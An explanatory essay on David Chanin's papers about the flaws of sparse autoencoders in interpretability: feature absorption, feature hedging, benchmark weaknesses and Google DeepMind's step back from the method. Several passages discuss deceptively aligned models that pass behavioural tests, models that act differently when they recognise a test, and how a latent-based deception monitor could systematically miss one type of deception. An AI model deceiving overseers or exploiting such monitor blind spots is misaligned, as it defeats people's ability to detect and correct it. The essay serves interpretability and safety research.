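# David Chanin on the limits of sparse autoencoders

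## What sparse autoencoders are meant to do, and Chanin's work on them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into separate, understandable concepts. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. David Chanin, a researcher at University College London, has argued in a series of papers since 2024 that the usual way of training SAEs can favour incorrect solutions, so a unit that seems to represent a single concept may capture only part of it or mix several concepts.

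People want such a tool because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, developers specify how a language model learns but not what it learns. Developers can test its behaviour, but tests cover only the situations that testers think of, and a model that behaved well in training while keeping other aims (called deceptive alignment) might pass them all. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that seeing inside a model might let people monitor it for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit its mechanisms, or predict what it will do in a situation nobody has tried.

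### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, which the network's layers then update in turn. The list at a given point is the model's activation for that token. Neurons, which each output a single number, do some of this updating. The obvious way to interpret the network is to find what makes each neuron fire, meaning output a number above zero.

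Early interpretability work tried to interpret individual neurons, following neuroscience, and it went badly. Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in image models that fire for both "poetry" and "dice". It also reports that when researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. Sharkey and colleagues add that attention heads, the other natural parts of these networks, are no easier to interpret.

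The usual explanation has two steps. The first is the linear representation hypothesis, the view that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions for the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. A direction is a pattern across the whole list of numbers, so it need not line up with any one neuron. The second step is superposition, in which a model uses directions that overlap slightly. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles.

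Concepts whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), and two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in size. If 34 concepts with random directions are active at equal strength and someone tries to read off a 35th that is absent, the stray contributions add up to roughly 0.2 of one concept's strength, which is tolerable. With 16,000 active at once, they would add up to more than four times that strength, and the reading would be worthless. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the many possible concepts are active at a time.

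In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) chose similar figures for an artificial model, which has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with 34 concepts active on average. Each concept's direction has a similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. They estimate that Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google that much of this research uses, would be about equally crowded if it held a billion concepts. Chanin explains in his post *How much superposition is there* that they chose about 16,000 concepts for speed, and that this turned out to be plenty.

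### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large stock, then reading it means finding the stock and working out which members are present. The general problem is much older than language models; Barez and colleagues trace SAEs back to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. An SAE is an approximate way of solving it with two layers. The encoder takes the activation x and computes a list f of values, one for each unit of the SAE. These units are called latents. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the latents:

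f = σ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of the matrix W_enc works as a detector for one latent. The encoder takes the dot product of the row and the activation, which is large when the activation points in the row's direction. The bias b_enc adjusts how large this product must be for each latent to fire. In the simplest case, the function σ sets every negative result to zero, so that the latent does not fire. Each column of W_dec is the direction that a latent adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it fires. The bias b_dec is a constant that the encoder subtracts at the start and the decoder adds back at the end.

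Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second term, weighted by λ, encourages sparsity. An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions, so without a constraint on sparsity it could copy its input through in countless meaningless ways. In the standard version, S is the sum of the latent values (an L1 penalty). The TopK design has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each token. BatchTopK does the same across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. Many designs also add a third term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

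Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada". Its activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". To follow it through the equations, give these concepts invented strengths of 3, 2, 1 and 1, suppose that all directions are at right angles, and take an ideal SAE with one latent for each concept and no biases. The encoder row for "country" then returns 3, because the other three directions contribute nothing to it. The rows for the others return 2, 1 and 1, and the row for "French poetry" returns 0, as do thousands more. The decoder adds three parts "country" to two parts "North America" and one part each of the rest, which gives back the original activation exactly. The reconstruction error is 0 and the L1 penalty is 7λ. (In a real model the directions overlap, so "French poetry" might return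 0.2, and the encoder needs a negative bias or a threshold to push it down to zero.)

If only three latents can fire, the ideal SAE has to drop "noun" or "starts with C", and its reconstruction error on this token rises from 0 to 1. Any other set of latents that brings the error below 1 with only three active would do better in training, whether or not those latents still stand for "country" and "North America". Neither term of the loss measures whether a latent matches a concept that the model uses. Researchers expect good reconstruction and sparsity together to produce this match, and Chanin's papers study the cases where they do not.

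Before training an SAE, researchers must choose its width, which is the number of latents, and its L0, which is the average number of latents that fire on a token. In the ideal SAE, four latents fired on "Canada". Researchers set L0 directly in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and by tuning λ in SAEs with a penalty. The values in use vary widely. Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection includes SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, some of them with an L0 between 50 and 110, and the AI company Anthropic has trained one with about 34 million latents and an L0 below 300.

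### The claims of 2023 and 2024

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained that very wide SAE for *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), the high point of early optimism about the method. In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team had reported that an SAE could recover monosemantic units, each standing for one concept, from a tiny one-layer language model. Nobody knew whether this would also work on a model that people used. In May 2024, the team reported that it did for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model.

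They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle of the model. One latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on discussions of neuroscience. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some to pictures of it, although the team had trained the SAEs on text alone. Changing a latent's value could change what the model wrote. Safety researchers were most interested in latents that seemed to represent backdoors in code, deception, power-seeking, flattery of the user and biological weapons.

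In the winter of 2024–25, a post from a training programme for safety researchers, *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, described the hope of using SAEs to find internal units for behaviours such as lying and strategic deception, and then to detect and control them. An SAE also needs no labelled examples, so it might find a dangerous concept that nobody had thought to look for.

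Templeton and colleagues were more careful than some of their readers. They warned that a model can represent lying without itself lying, and called the work very preliminary. Their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be missing, and around 65% of the latents in the widest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. By November 2026, Barez and colleagues were devoting a section of their survey to the ways SAEs go wrong, including duplicate latents and latents that change with the random starting point of training. They consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can handle the safety problems that behavioural tests miss.

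### Latents and true features

In the Anthropic paper, "feature" refers to both the units of the SAE and the concepts in the model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use separate terms for the two. A latent is a unit of the SAE, and anyone can inspect it. A true feature is a concept direction that the language model itself uses, and nobody has a list of these for a real model. People name a latent by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly, and a name such as "deception" is a guess that the latent matches a true feature.

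The guess can fail in two ways, because the latent may fire when the concept is absent or fail to fire when it is present. Templeton and colleagues tested for the first failure. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activations for each of a few hand-picked latents, and the strong activations nearly always fitted the label. They acknowledged that the second failure was harder to measure at scale. For a safety monitor, the second is surely worse, since a monitor that detects only some kinds of deception invites false confidence.

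Researchers can check for both by comparing a latent with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. For "starts with S", they collect the activations of many tokens, mark which tokens start with S, and fit the direction that best separates the two groups, typically by logistic regression. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) scores latents against such probes on precision, the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases on which it fires. The paper also uses k-sparse probing, which picks the k most useful latents for a concept and then fits a probe on those alone. If one latent does nearly as well as a full probe, the SAE represents the concept mostly in that latent. If the score keeps rising as k grows, the SAE has spread the concept across several latents.

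Probes are an imperfect standard for judging SAEs. They need well-chosen examples, and, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, they find what correlates with a concept, which may not be what the model uses. The true features are known for certain only in synthetic data, where the experimenter defines them, decides when they fire, and trains an SAE on their sums. Most of Chanin's papers use synthetic data to show why a fault arises and real language models to check whether it also occurs there.

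### Chanin's papers

Chanin wrote the absorption paper at University College London and LASR Labs, a London research programme in AI safety. The 2026 papers also list MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which trains people for safety research, and Decode Research as affiliations. Joseph Bloom, a co-author of the absorption paper, co-founded Decode Research to build infrastructure for the field. Chanin also works on SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs, and many of these experiments use its tools.

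Chanin's earliest paper in ML Anthology, an index of conference papers, is a co-authored 2024 study of the reliability of steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *A is for Absorption*, on general latents that fail to fire on some of their own cases, followed in September 2024. SAEBench, a suite of SAE tests by fifteen authors, came out in 2025. In May of that year, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) proposed an explanation in *Feature Hedging* for the disappointing results that were turning some researchers away from SAEs. *Sparse but Wrong*, also from 2025, is about setting L0. The two 2026 papers are about how to tell a good SAE from a bad one. *SynthSAEBench* uses synthetic data for this, and in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audits the tests in SAEBench.

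Throughout this work Chanin accepts the linear picture and builds the synthetic tests so that it holds exactly. Chanin argues that even then, ordinary training can reward latents that do not match the true features. Chanin treats this as a fault to be repaired. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues call the problems fundamental but hope that drawing attention to them will lead to SAEs that work.

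## 2024: general latents that fail to fire

Researchers had known since 2023 that an SAE's latents depend on its width. In a wider SAE, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent, so "mathematics" might become "algebra" and "geometry". This is called feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues give an example from Gemma Scope, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with an uppercase "L". This kind of splitting does little harm, because anyone who wants all the tokens that start with either can find both latents and combine them.

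Feature absorption resembles splitting, but the general latent fails to fire on some tokens it seems to cover. In another Gemma Scope SAE, the same team found a latent that most people would label "starts with S" after seeing where it fires. It does not fire on the token "short", but a latent for variants of that word ("short", "SHORT") does, and that latent's decoder direction contains some of the "starts with S" direction. The reconstruction of "short" therefore still includes information about the first letter, but this information comes from a latent where nobody would look for it. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper by Chanin and colleagues for an oral presentation in 2025.

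### Why training rewards the gap

The explanation needs only a parent concept, such as "starts with S", and a child concept, such as "short", that never occurs without the parent. Chanin and colleagues made four synthetic features with perpendicular directions and used an L1 penalty to train a four-latent SAE on sums of those features. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent for each.

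The team then made the second feature (the child) fire only when the first (the parent) was present, still on 5% of inputs. After training, the parent's latent fired only when the child was absent, and the decoder direction of the child's latent was a mix of both features. The autoencoder recovered the other two features as cleanly as before.

The parent is present alone on 20% of inputs and together with the child on 5%. An SAE that matched the true features would fire one latent on the 20% and two on the 5%, an average of 0.30 firings per input (leaving out the two unrelated features). The absorbing SAE fires only one latent on each of these inputs, an average of 0.25. Both SAEs reconstruct every input perfectly, so the absorbing SAE has the lower loss because the sparsity term penalises its fewer firings less.

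The L1 penalty sums latent values instead of counting firings, so the reduction is smaller. SAEs with this penalty normally keep every decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by lengthening the directions and lowering the values. The parent and child directions add up to a vector of length √2, so the child's latent needs a value of about 1.41 to rebuild both. The penalty is then 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the ideal SAE.

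An appendix to the paper proves the point for a whole family of solutions. Let f₁ be the parent's direction and f₂ the child's, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The encoder rows e and decoder directions d of the two latents are:

e₁ = f₁ − δf₂, e₂ = f₂

d₁ = f₁, d₂ = f₂ + δf₁

If the input is f₁ alone, the parent's latent takes the value 1, the child's takes 0, and the output is f₁. If the input is f₁ + f₂, the parent's latent takes the value 1 − δ and the child's takes 1. The output is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁, which equals f₁ + f₂ whatever δ is. Reconstruction is therefore perfect throughout. If p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that the parent is present alone, the average penalty is

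p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

This falls as δ rises, as long as the child sometimes occurs. The proof lets d₂ grow longer than 1, so it would give a toy penalty of 0.25 under full absorption. With unit-length directions, (2 − δ) becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1, so the incentive to absorb remains but is weaker.

The proof compares only solutions within this one family, so a solution of another form might do even better. But the toy SAE's training was not restricted to this family, and it converged to this solution.

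Real concepts are less regular, so Chanin and colleagues loosened the assumptions. When they let the parent's strength vary, its latent sometimes fired weakly alongside the child's, which they call partial absorption. It fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and not at all when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. The child's latent can add the two directions only in a fixed ratio, and the parent's latent corrects that ratio by firing weakly when the parent is strong. In another test, where the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both were present.

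A BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty, also showed absorption. The test had twelve features, of which about 2.14 fired per input on average, but the SAE could use an average of only two latents per input. Absorption reduces the number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within that limit. The test therefore doesn't show whether absorption would also occur with a looser limit.

### The first-letter test

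Testing a language model for absorption requires a concept whose true cases are beyond dispute and which the model demonstrably uses. Chanin and colleagues chose spelling, which meets both requirements. They showed Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word, a task the model does well. They recorded the activations at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words, keeping the rest for testing. For each letter, they then took the latent whose encoder row was closest in direction to the probe.

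They did this for the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and no SAE matched the probes. At low L0, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. At high L0, they missed fewer words but fired wrongly more often. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was highest at an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. The best L0 differed between letters, though, and rare ones such as "z" did best at the lowest L0, so the paper warns against inferring an optimal L0 from the averages.

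The "short" case shows that low recall can have a more specific cause than poor detection. In a layer-3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, the "starts with S" latent, number 6510, has an F1 of 0.81. On "short", latent 1085 fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 would have.

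To test whether the model uses this contribution, the team set latents to zero one at a time (an ablation) and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score of the other letters. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back so that inserting the SAE would not itself change the output. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered the relative score by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the S-probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect almost disappeared. So the model gets the first letter of "short" from the S component of that latent.

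Chanin and colleagues built a metric to count such cases. To allow for harmless splitting, it counts an extra latent as one of a letter's main latents if adding it raises the F1 of a k-sparse probe by more than 0.03. (The second "L" latent raises it by about 0.08.) The metric then collects the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires, and estimates every latent's ablation effect on them. A word counts as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and that latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

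Wider SAEs had higher absorption rates, and so did sparser ones. Rates also varied widely between letters, with no obvious pattern across layers. Wide SAEs probably absorb more because they have more word-level latents, each of which can cause absorption. This is awkward because people train wide SAEs to get more specific concepts. Raising L0 reduces absorption but lowers precision, and the paper concludes that adjusting width and sparsity will not solve the problem.

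The team found absorption in every SAE they tested. They tested the Gemma Scope SAEs, which use a design called JumpReLU with a learned firing threshold for each latent. They also trained L1 SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. The results are good evidence that absorption is not specific to one model or SAE design. But they all come from a single task, and spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, since every common word is a possible child of its first letter.

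For that task, the metric probably undercounts absorption. It leaves out words on which a main latent fires weakly and words whose letter comes from two or more absorbing latents jointly. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the activation at the original word no longer affects the answer. The paper sketches a variant for later layers that measures how much of the probe direction a latent contributes, but this variant doesn't test whether the latent has a causal effect.

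The team also tried to make the model name a wrong letter by zeroing the latent for the true letter and setting the latent for another letter to its usual value. With the best SAEs this worked fairly well on average, but the model's answer switched completely for some words and did not change for others. Absorption may account for some of the failures, since zeroing a latent that is already at zero does nothing.

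### Is there a fact about when a latent should fire?

Talking about a gap assumes that "starts with S" is the right unit. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give reasons to doubt that SAEs find the right units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

They tested completeness by moving latents from wide SAEs into narrow ones, mostly on GPT-2. If the reconstruction error fell, the added latent held information that the narrow SAE lacked. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 (including one for the phrase "make sure") had no close counterpart in an SAE half as wide. To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included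 scientists, famous people, "German" and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, though the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

One could use this to object to the absorption paper. If no set of units is the correct one, then "S-words other than 'short'" is as good a unit as "S-words", and when a latent tracks that unit, its failure to fire on "short" is not an error.

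This objection seems weak against the first-letter study. Chanin and colleagues call a latent interpretable if it behaves the way a reasonable inspection of its firings suggests. Latent 6510 looks like a detector of words that start with S, but it fails to fire on "short". Whether a word starts with S is a plain fact, so identifying this failure doesn't require a canonical set of units. The ablation also shows that the model reads the first letter of "short" from a direction that the probe found across S-words in general. Someone who relied on latent 6510 would therefore be wrong about both the word's first letter and what the model uses to identify it.

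Some of the evidence from Leask and colleagues supports the absorption account. Their Einstein latent contains part of a "starts with E" direction, which absorption would produce. They also attribute composite latents to the sparsity penalty, and their example doesn't need a hierarchy. Given three colours and three shapes, an SAE can describe each input with two out of six simple latents, or with one out of nine combinations such as "blue square". The penalty favours the combinations. The two papers share a co-author, Bloom, and Chanin and colleagues are particularly hopeful that an extension of meta-SAEs could solve or reduce absorption.

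The objection has more force for concepts that lack a clear definition. Even for first letters, splitting and absorption differ in degree. The metric counts the two "L" latents as a split because each covers a large share of the cases, and treats "short" as absorbed because it covers very few. People may disagree about whether bluffing in a card game counts as deception. A latent that never fired on bluffs might have a gap, or it might track a narrower concept that the model really uses, and a probe trained on someone's labels would reflect that person's view. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several widths and keep the one that suits the task.

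### Latents as safety monitors

Chanin and colleagues studied the first letters of words, which don't matter for safety, because they could check them. They worry about the use of latents to detect things like bias or deception. People name a latent after the texts on which it fires, so the name doesn't show which cases it misses. *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* describes a hypothetical latent that everyone thinks represents "deception" but that actually represents "deception-except-deception-in-2027". The post argues that such latents could do more harm than good until someone fixes the training method.

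The mechanism suggests that the misses would not be random. A general latent fails to fire where the SAE has a more specific latent, and an SAE tends to have specific latents for things that are common in its training data. A monitor built on a general deception latent might therefore miss one familiar type of deception, such as false claims about test results, and work well on everything else. A spot check on other types would not reveal the problem. Neither the paper nor the post demonstrates this for a real deception latent. It is a reasonable inference from the spelling results, since the toy result needs only a parent concept and a child concept, and most concepts have subtypes (the post's example is elephants and animals).

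Absorption also makes it harder to find circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a computation in a model. Researchers hoped to describe each circuit with a few latents. A circuit for naming first letters might need about 26 letter latents if those were reliable. With absorption, it also needs the "short" latent and one for each of the other absorbed words.

The post predicts the same fault in any method that relies on sparsity, including all the common SAE designs as well as transcoders and crosscoders, which are related tools for following features across layers. It notes that other researchers had already found absorption in transcoders.

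Absorption is much less dangerous when people know where it occurs, so some people have looked for ways to detect it in a finished SAE. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* (2025) proposes searching for latents that have similar effects on the model but never fire on the same token, as the "starts with S" and "short" latents do. The post also discusses the method's shortcomings.

### Tied weights

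The follow-up post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that absorption disappears in toy models if each latent has to use the same vector in the encoder and the decoder, an arrangement known as tied weights. Under full absorption, the parent's latent detects f₁ − f₂ but adds f₁, and the child's latent detects f₂ but adds f₁ + f₂. Tied weights rule out both mismatches. For example, a latent for "short" that added the S direction would also have to respond to that direction, and so to every other S-word. With tied weights, the toy SAE recovered the true features, even when ten features shared nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was then imperfect.

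The post included no test of tied weights on a language model. One reader recalled that early SAEs had tied weights, and that Anthropic had found separate weights better at telling similar features apart. Another warned that SAEs lose a lot of sparsity on real problems without separate weights. A third thought toy models were too simple and symmetrical for separate weights to help, which would make tied weights look better there than they should. A member of the absorption project answered that sparsity is only a proxy for finding the model's own features, and that the extra sparsity might itself come from absorption. Settling this would require training tied SAEs on a real model and checking whether their latents still miss cases. *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* recommends a different remedy, Matryoshka SAEs, in which a small group of latents has to rebuild the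 whole input on its own. This makes it harder for a general latent in that group to leave cases to more specific latents outside it.

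## Early 2025: labs step back from SAEs, and Chanin offers an explanation

An SAE with flawed latents might still be worth using if it does some practical task better than the alternatives. In early 2025, three groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on such tasks and found that the SAEs mostly did worse.

### Tests against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well latents could detect a concept in a text and steer the model to write about it. Steering meant adding the latent's direction to the model's activations. The paper used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in the larger Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it.

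For each concept, the team collected 144 training texts, half of which contained it. The test texts included hard cases, such as a related word used in a different sense. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it. For steering, another language model rated how well each answer included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent its English was. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a low rating on any one lowers it sharply.

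| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best separates the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
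| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection seems to come from bad labels. When the team ignored the labels and picked the latent that best separated the training texts, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels lean towards single words and miss abstract concepts. But 0.917 is hardly better than counting words, and picking latents this way requires labelled examples, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. Better selection did nothing for steering. (Linear probes steered even worse than SAEs, so a good detector isn't necessarily a good control.)

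Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. When they selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. LoRA scored 0.615 in AxBench, so nearly matching it is a large improvement on the SAEs' earlier 0.165, though still well short of prompting.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested detection under difficult conditions, where an SAE's ready-made concepts might be most valuable. The team compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary methods when training examples were scarce, one class was much rarer than the other, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. The SAE probes had no consistent advantage. SAEs also seemed useful for finding accidental patterns in datasets, until the team got similar results without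 them. In the post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team writes that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. They had wanted SAEs to succeed, and they don't rule out that SAEs help with other tasks.

### What Google DeepMind gave up and what it kept

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which had released Gemma Scope, published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They had reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already be useful for some easier task.

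The team chose to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included a jailbreak, which is text that tries to get around a model's refusals. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The team trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. They thought SAEs might have an advantage here, because a probe that uses only a few latents is less able to learn accidental patterns.

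An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single latent could fit the training examples. About 20 together could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It too did worse on the new data, which suggests that the SAE discards information about harmful intent.

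DeepMind's team stopped fundamental SAE research, meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs, at least for the short term. It kept SAEs as a tool, mainly for exploring puzzling behaviour. SAEs had helped in this project by revealing formatting quirks that distinguished the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The team planned next to compare versions of a model, study models that researchers deliberately make deceptive, and interpret models that reason before they answer.

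Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but they didn't argue that everyone should stop working on them. Their reasons included the harmful-intent result, the two studies above, a failed attempt to make models forget knowledge, and faults such as absorption. They could imagine returning to SAEs if the core faults became more tractable, and they called Matryoshka SAEs an optimistic sign. They wanted future work to find out why SAEs fail and fix it, and Chanin was already doing something close to this.

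Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with part of this reasoning. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts, a probe on a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe, in which case the experiment reveals little about SAEs in particular. Another commenter suggested that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the benchmark's "harmful intent", so an SAE could capture the model's concept correctly and still do worse than an ordinary probe. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would not have been concerning, but that such a large one implied the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

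Marks seems right about the probes that use a few latents. The objection is weaker against the probe on the reconstruction, which could use every latent that fired and still did worse.

### The debate in 2026

DeepMind's team did not return to its earlier hopes. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, its leader Neel Nanda described a study of models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Ambitious reverse engineering was useless for this study, but subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another worked. At Anthropic, Marks had never expected SAEs to give a complete account of a model, and was content to use them as a kind of clustering loosely linked to the model's mechanisms. Both labs still used SAEs for exploration in 2025, but the hope of a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had faded.

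A more basic doubt is whether SAEs learn much from training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first used synthetic data with 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although these SAEs explained 71% of the variance. The TopK design recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

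This test is harsh because, with 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the stray contributions to any reading add up to roughly 0.45 of one concept's strength, compared with about 0.2 in the artificial model of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Still, TopK's near-perfect score shows that the equal-frequency version was solvable, and the other designs failed despite good reconstruction scores.

The team then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding parts of them at or near random values. In the mildest version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs scored almost the same as normal ones on automatic interpretability ratings (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a concept with one latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

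Directions that stay "near random" can still change substantially during training. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 with any useful perpendicular direction, far above what chance would give in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The SAEs did worse when the team froze the decoder completely, accounting for only 58% of the variance, against 85% for a normal SAE, and the editing score fell to around 0.6. But even the frozen version matched a normal SAE at detecting concepts in one comparison, with both at 0.70, so that score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs themselves.

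Steering may have a separate problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the model's output scores changed. Few latents had a consistent effect. So a latent could stand for exactly one concept and still be an unreliable way to control the model.

### Hedging with a single latent

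Chanin does not appear to have commented directly on DeepMind's decision. *Feature Hedging*, from May 2025, doesn't cite DeepMind's post, but it starts from Wu's and Kantamneni's results and addresses why SAEs do worse than simple methods. Chanin and colleagues still call SAEs "a promising technique". They suspect that absorption and a second fault, feature hedging, may be among the main reasons for the poor results.

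Hedging occurs when an SAE has too few latents for all the concepts in its data, and the concepts are correlated. The smallest case has one latent and two concepts with perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂, each of strength 1. Suppose f₁ is present alone on 30% of inputs, both are present on 10%, and neither on the rest. The SAE can track only one concept, so ideally its latent would point along f₁ and ignore f₂.

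Let θ be the angle by which the latent tilts from f₁ towards f₂, and give the encoder and decoder the same direction. The SAE then rebuilds the part of the input that lies along the latent and loses the rest. The squared error is sin²θ when f₁ is alone and 1 − sin 2θ when both are present, so the expected error is

E(θ) = 0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The error is 0.100 for a latent that points exactly along f₁. It falls to a minimum of about 0.070 when the latent is tilted about 17° from f₁, where tan 2θ = 2 × 0.1/0.3. Training therefore favours this mixed latent over the correct one.

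Making f₂ rarer would reduce the tilt but not remove it. Tilting by a small angle θ (in radians) adds about 0.3θ² to the error when f₁ is alone and removes about 0.2θ when both are present, so a small enough tilt always lowers the error overall. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that f₁ usually comes with f₂, the best tilt is about 40°, close to an equal mixture.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case because f₂ never occurs without f₁, so the tilted latent fires on the same inputs as the correct one. Tied weights removed absorption in toy models, but they don't help here, since this calculation already assumes them. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, not from the pressure for sparsity that causes absorption.

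Strict hierarchy isn't necessary. Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs on two features and varied how often the second fired with the first:

- When the features were independent, the latent matched f₁ exactly. The decoder's constant term picked up f₂ at a strength of 0.2, which is how often f₂ fired.
- When f₂ fired on 20% of inputs with f₁ and 10% of inputs without it, the latent included some of f₂. A strong enough sparsity penalty removed this, because a latent that includes f₂ also fires on some inputs that contain only f₂.
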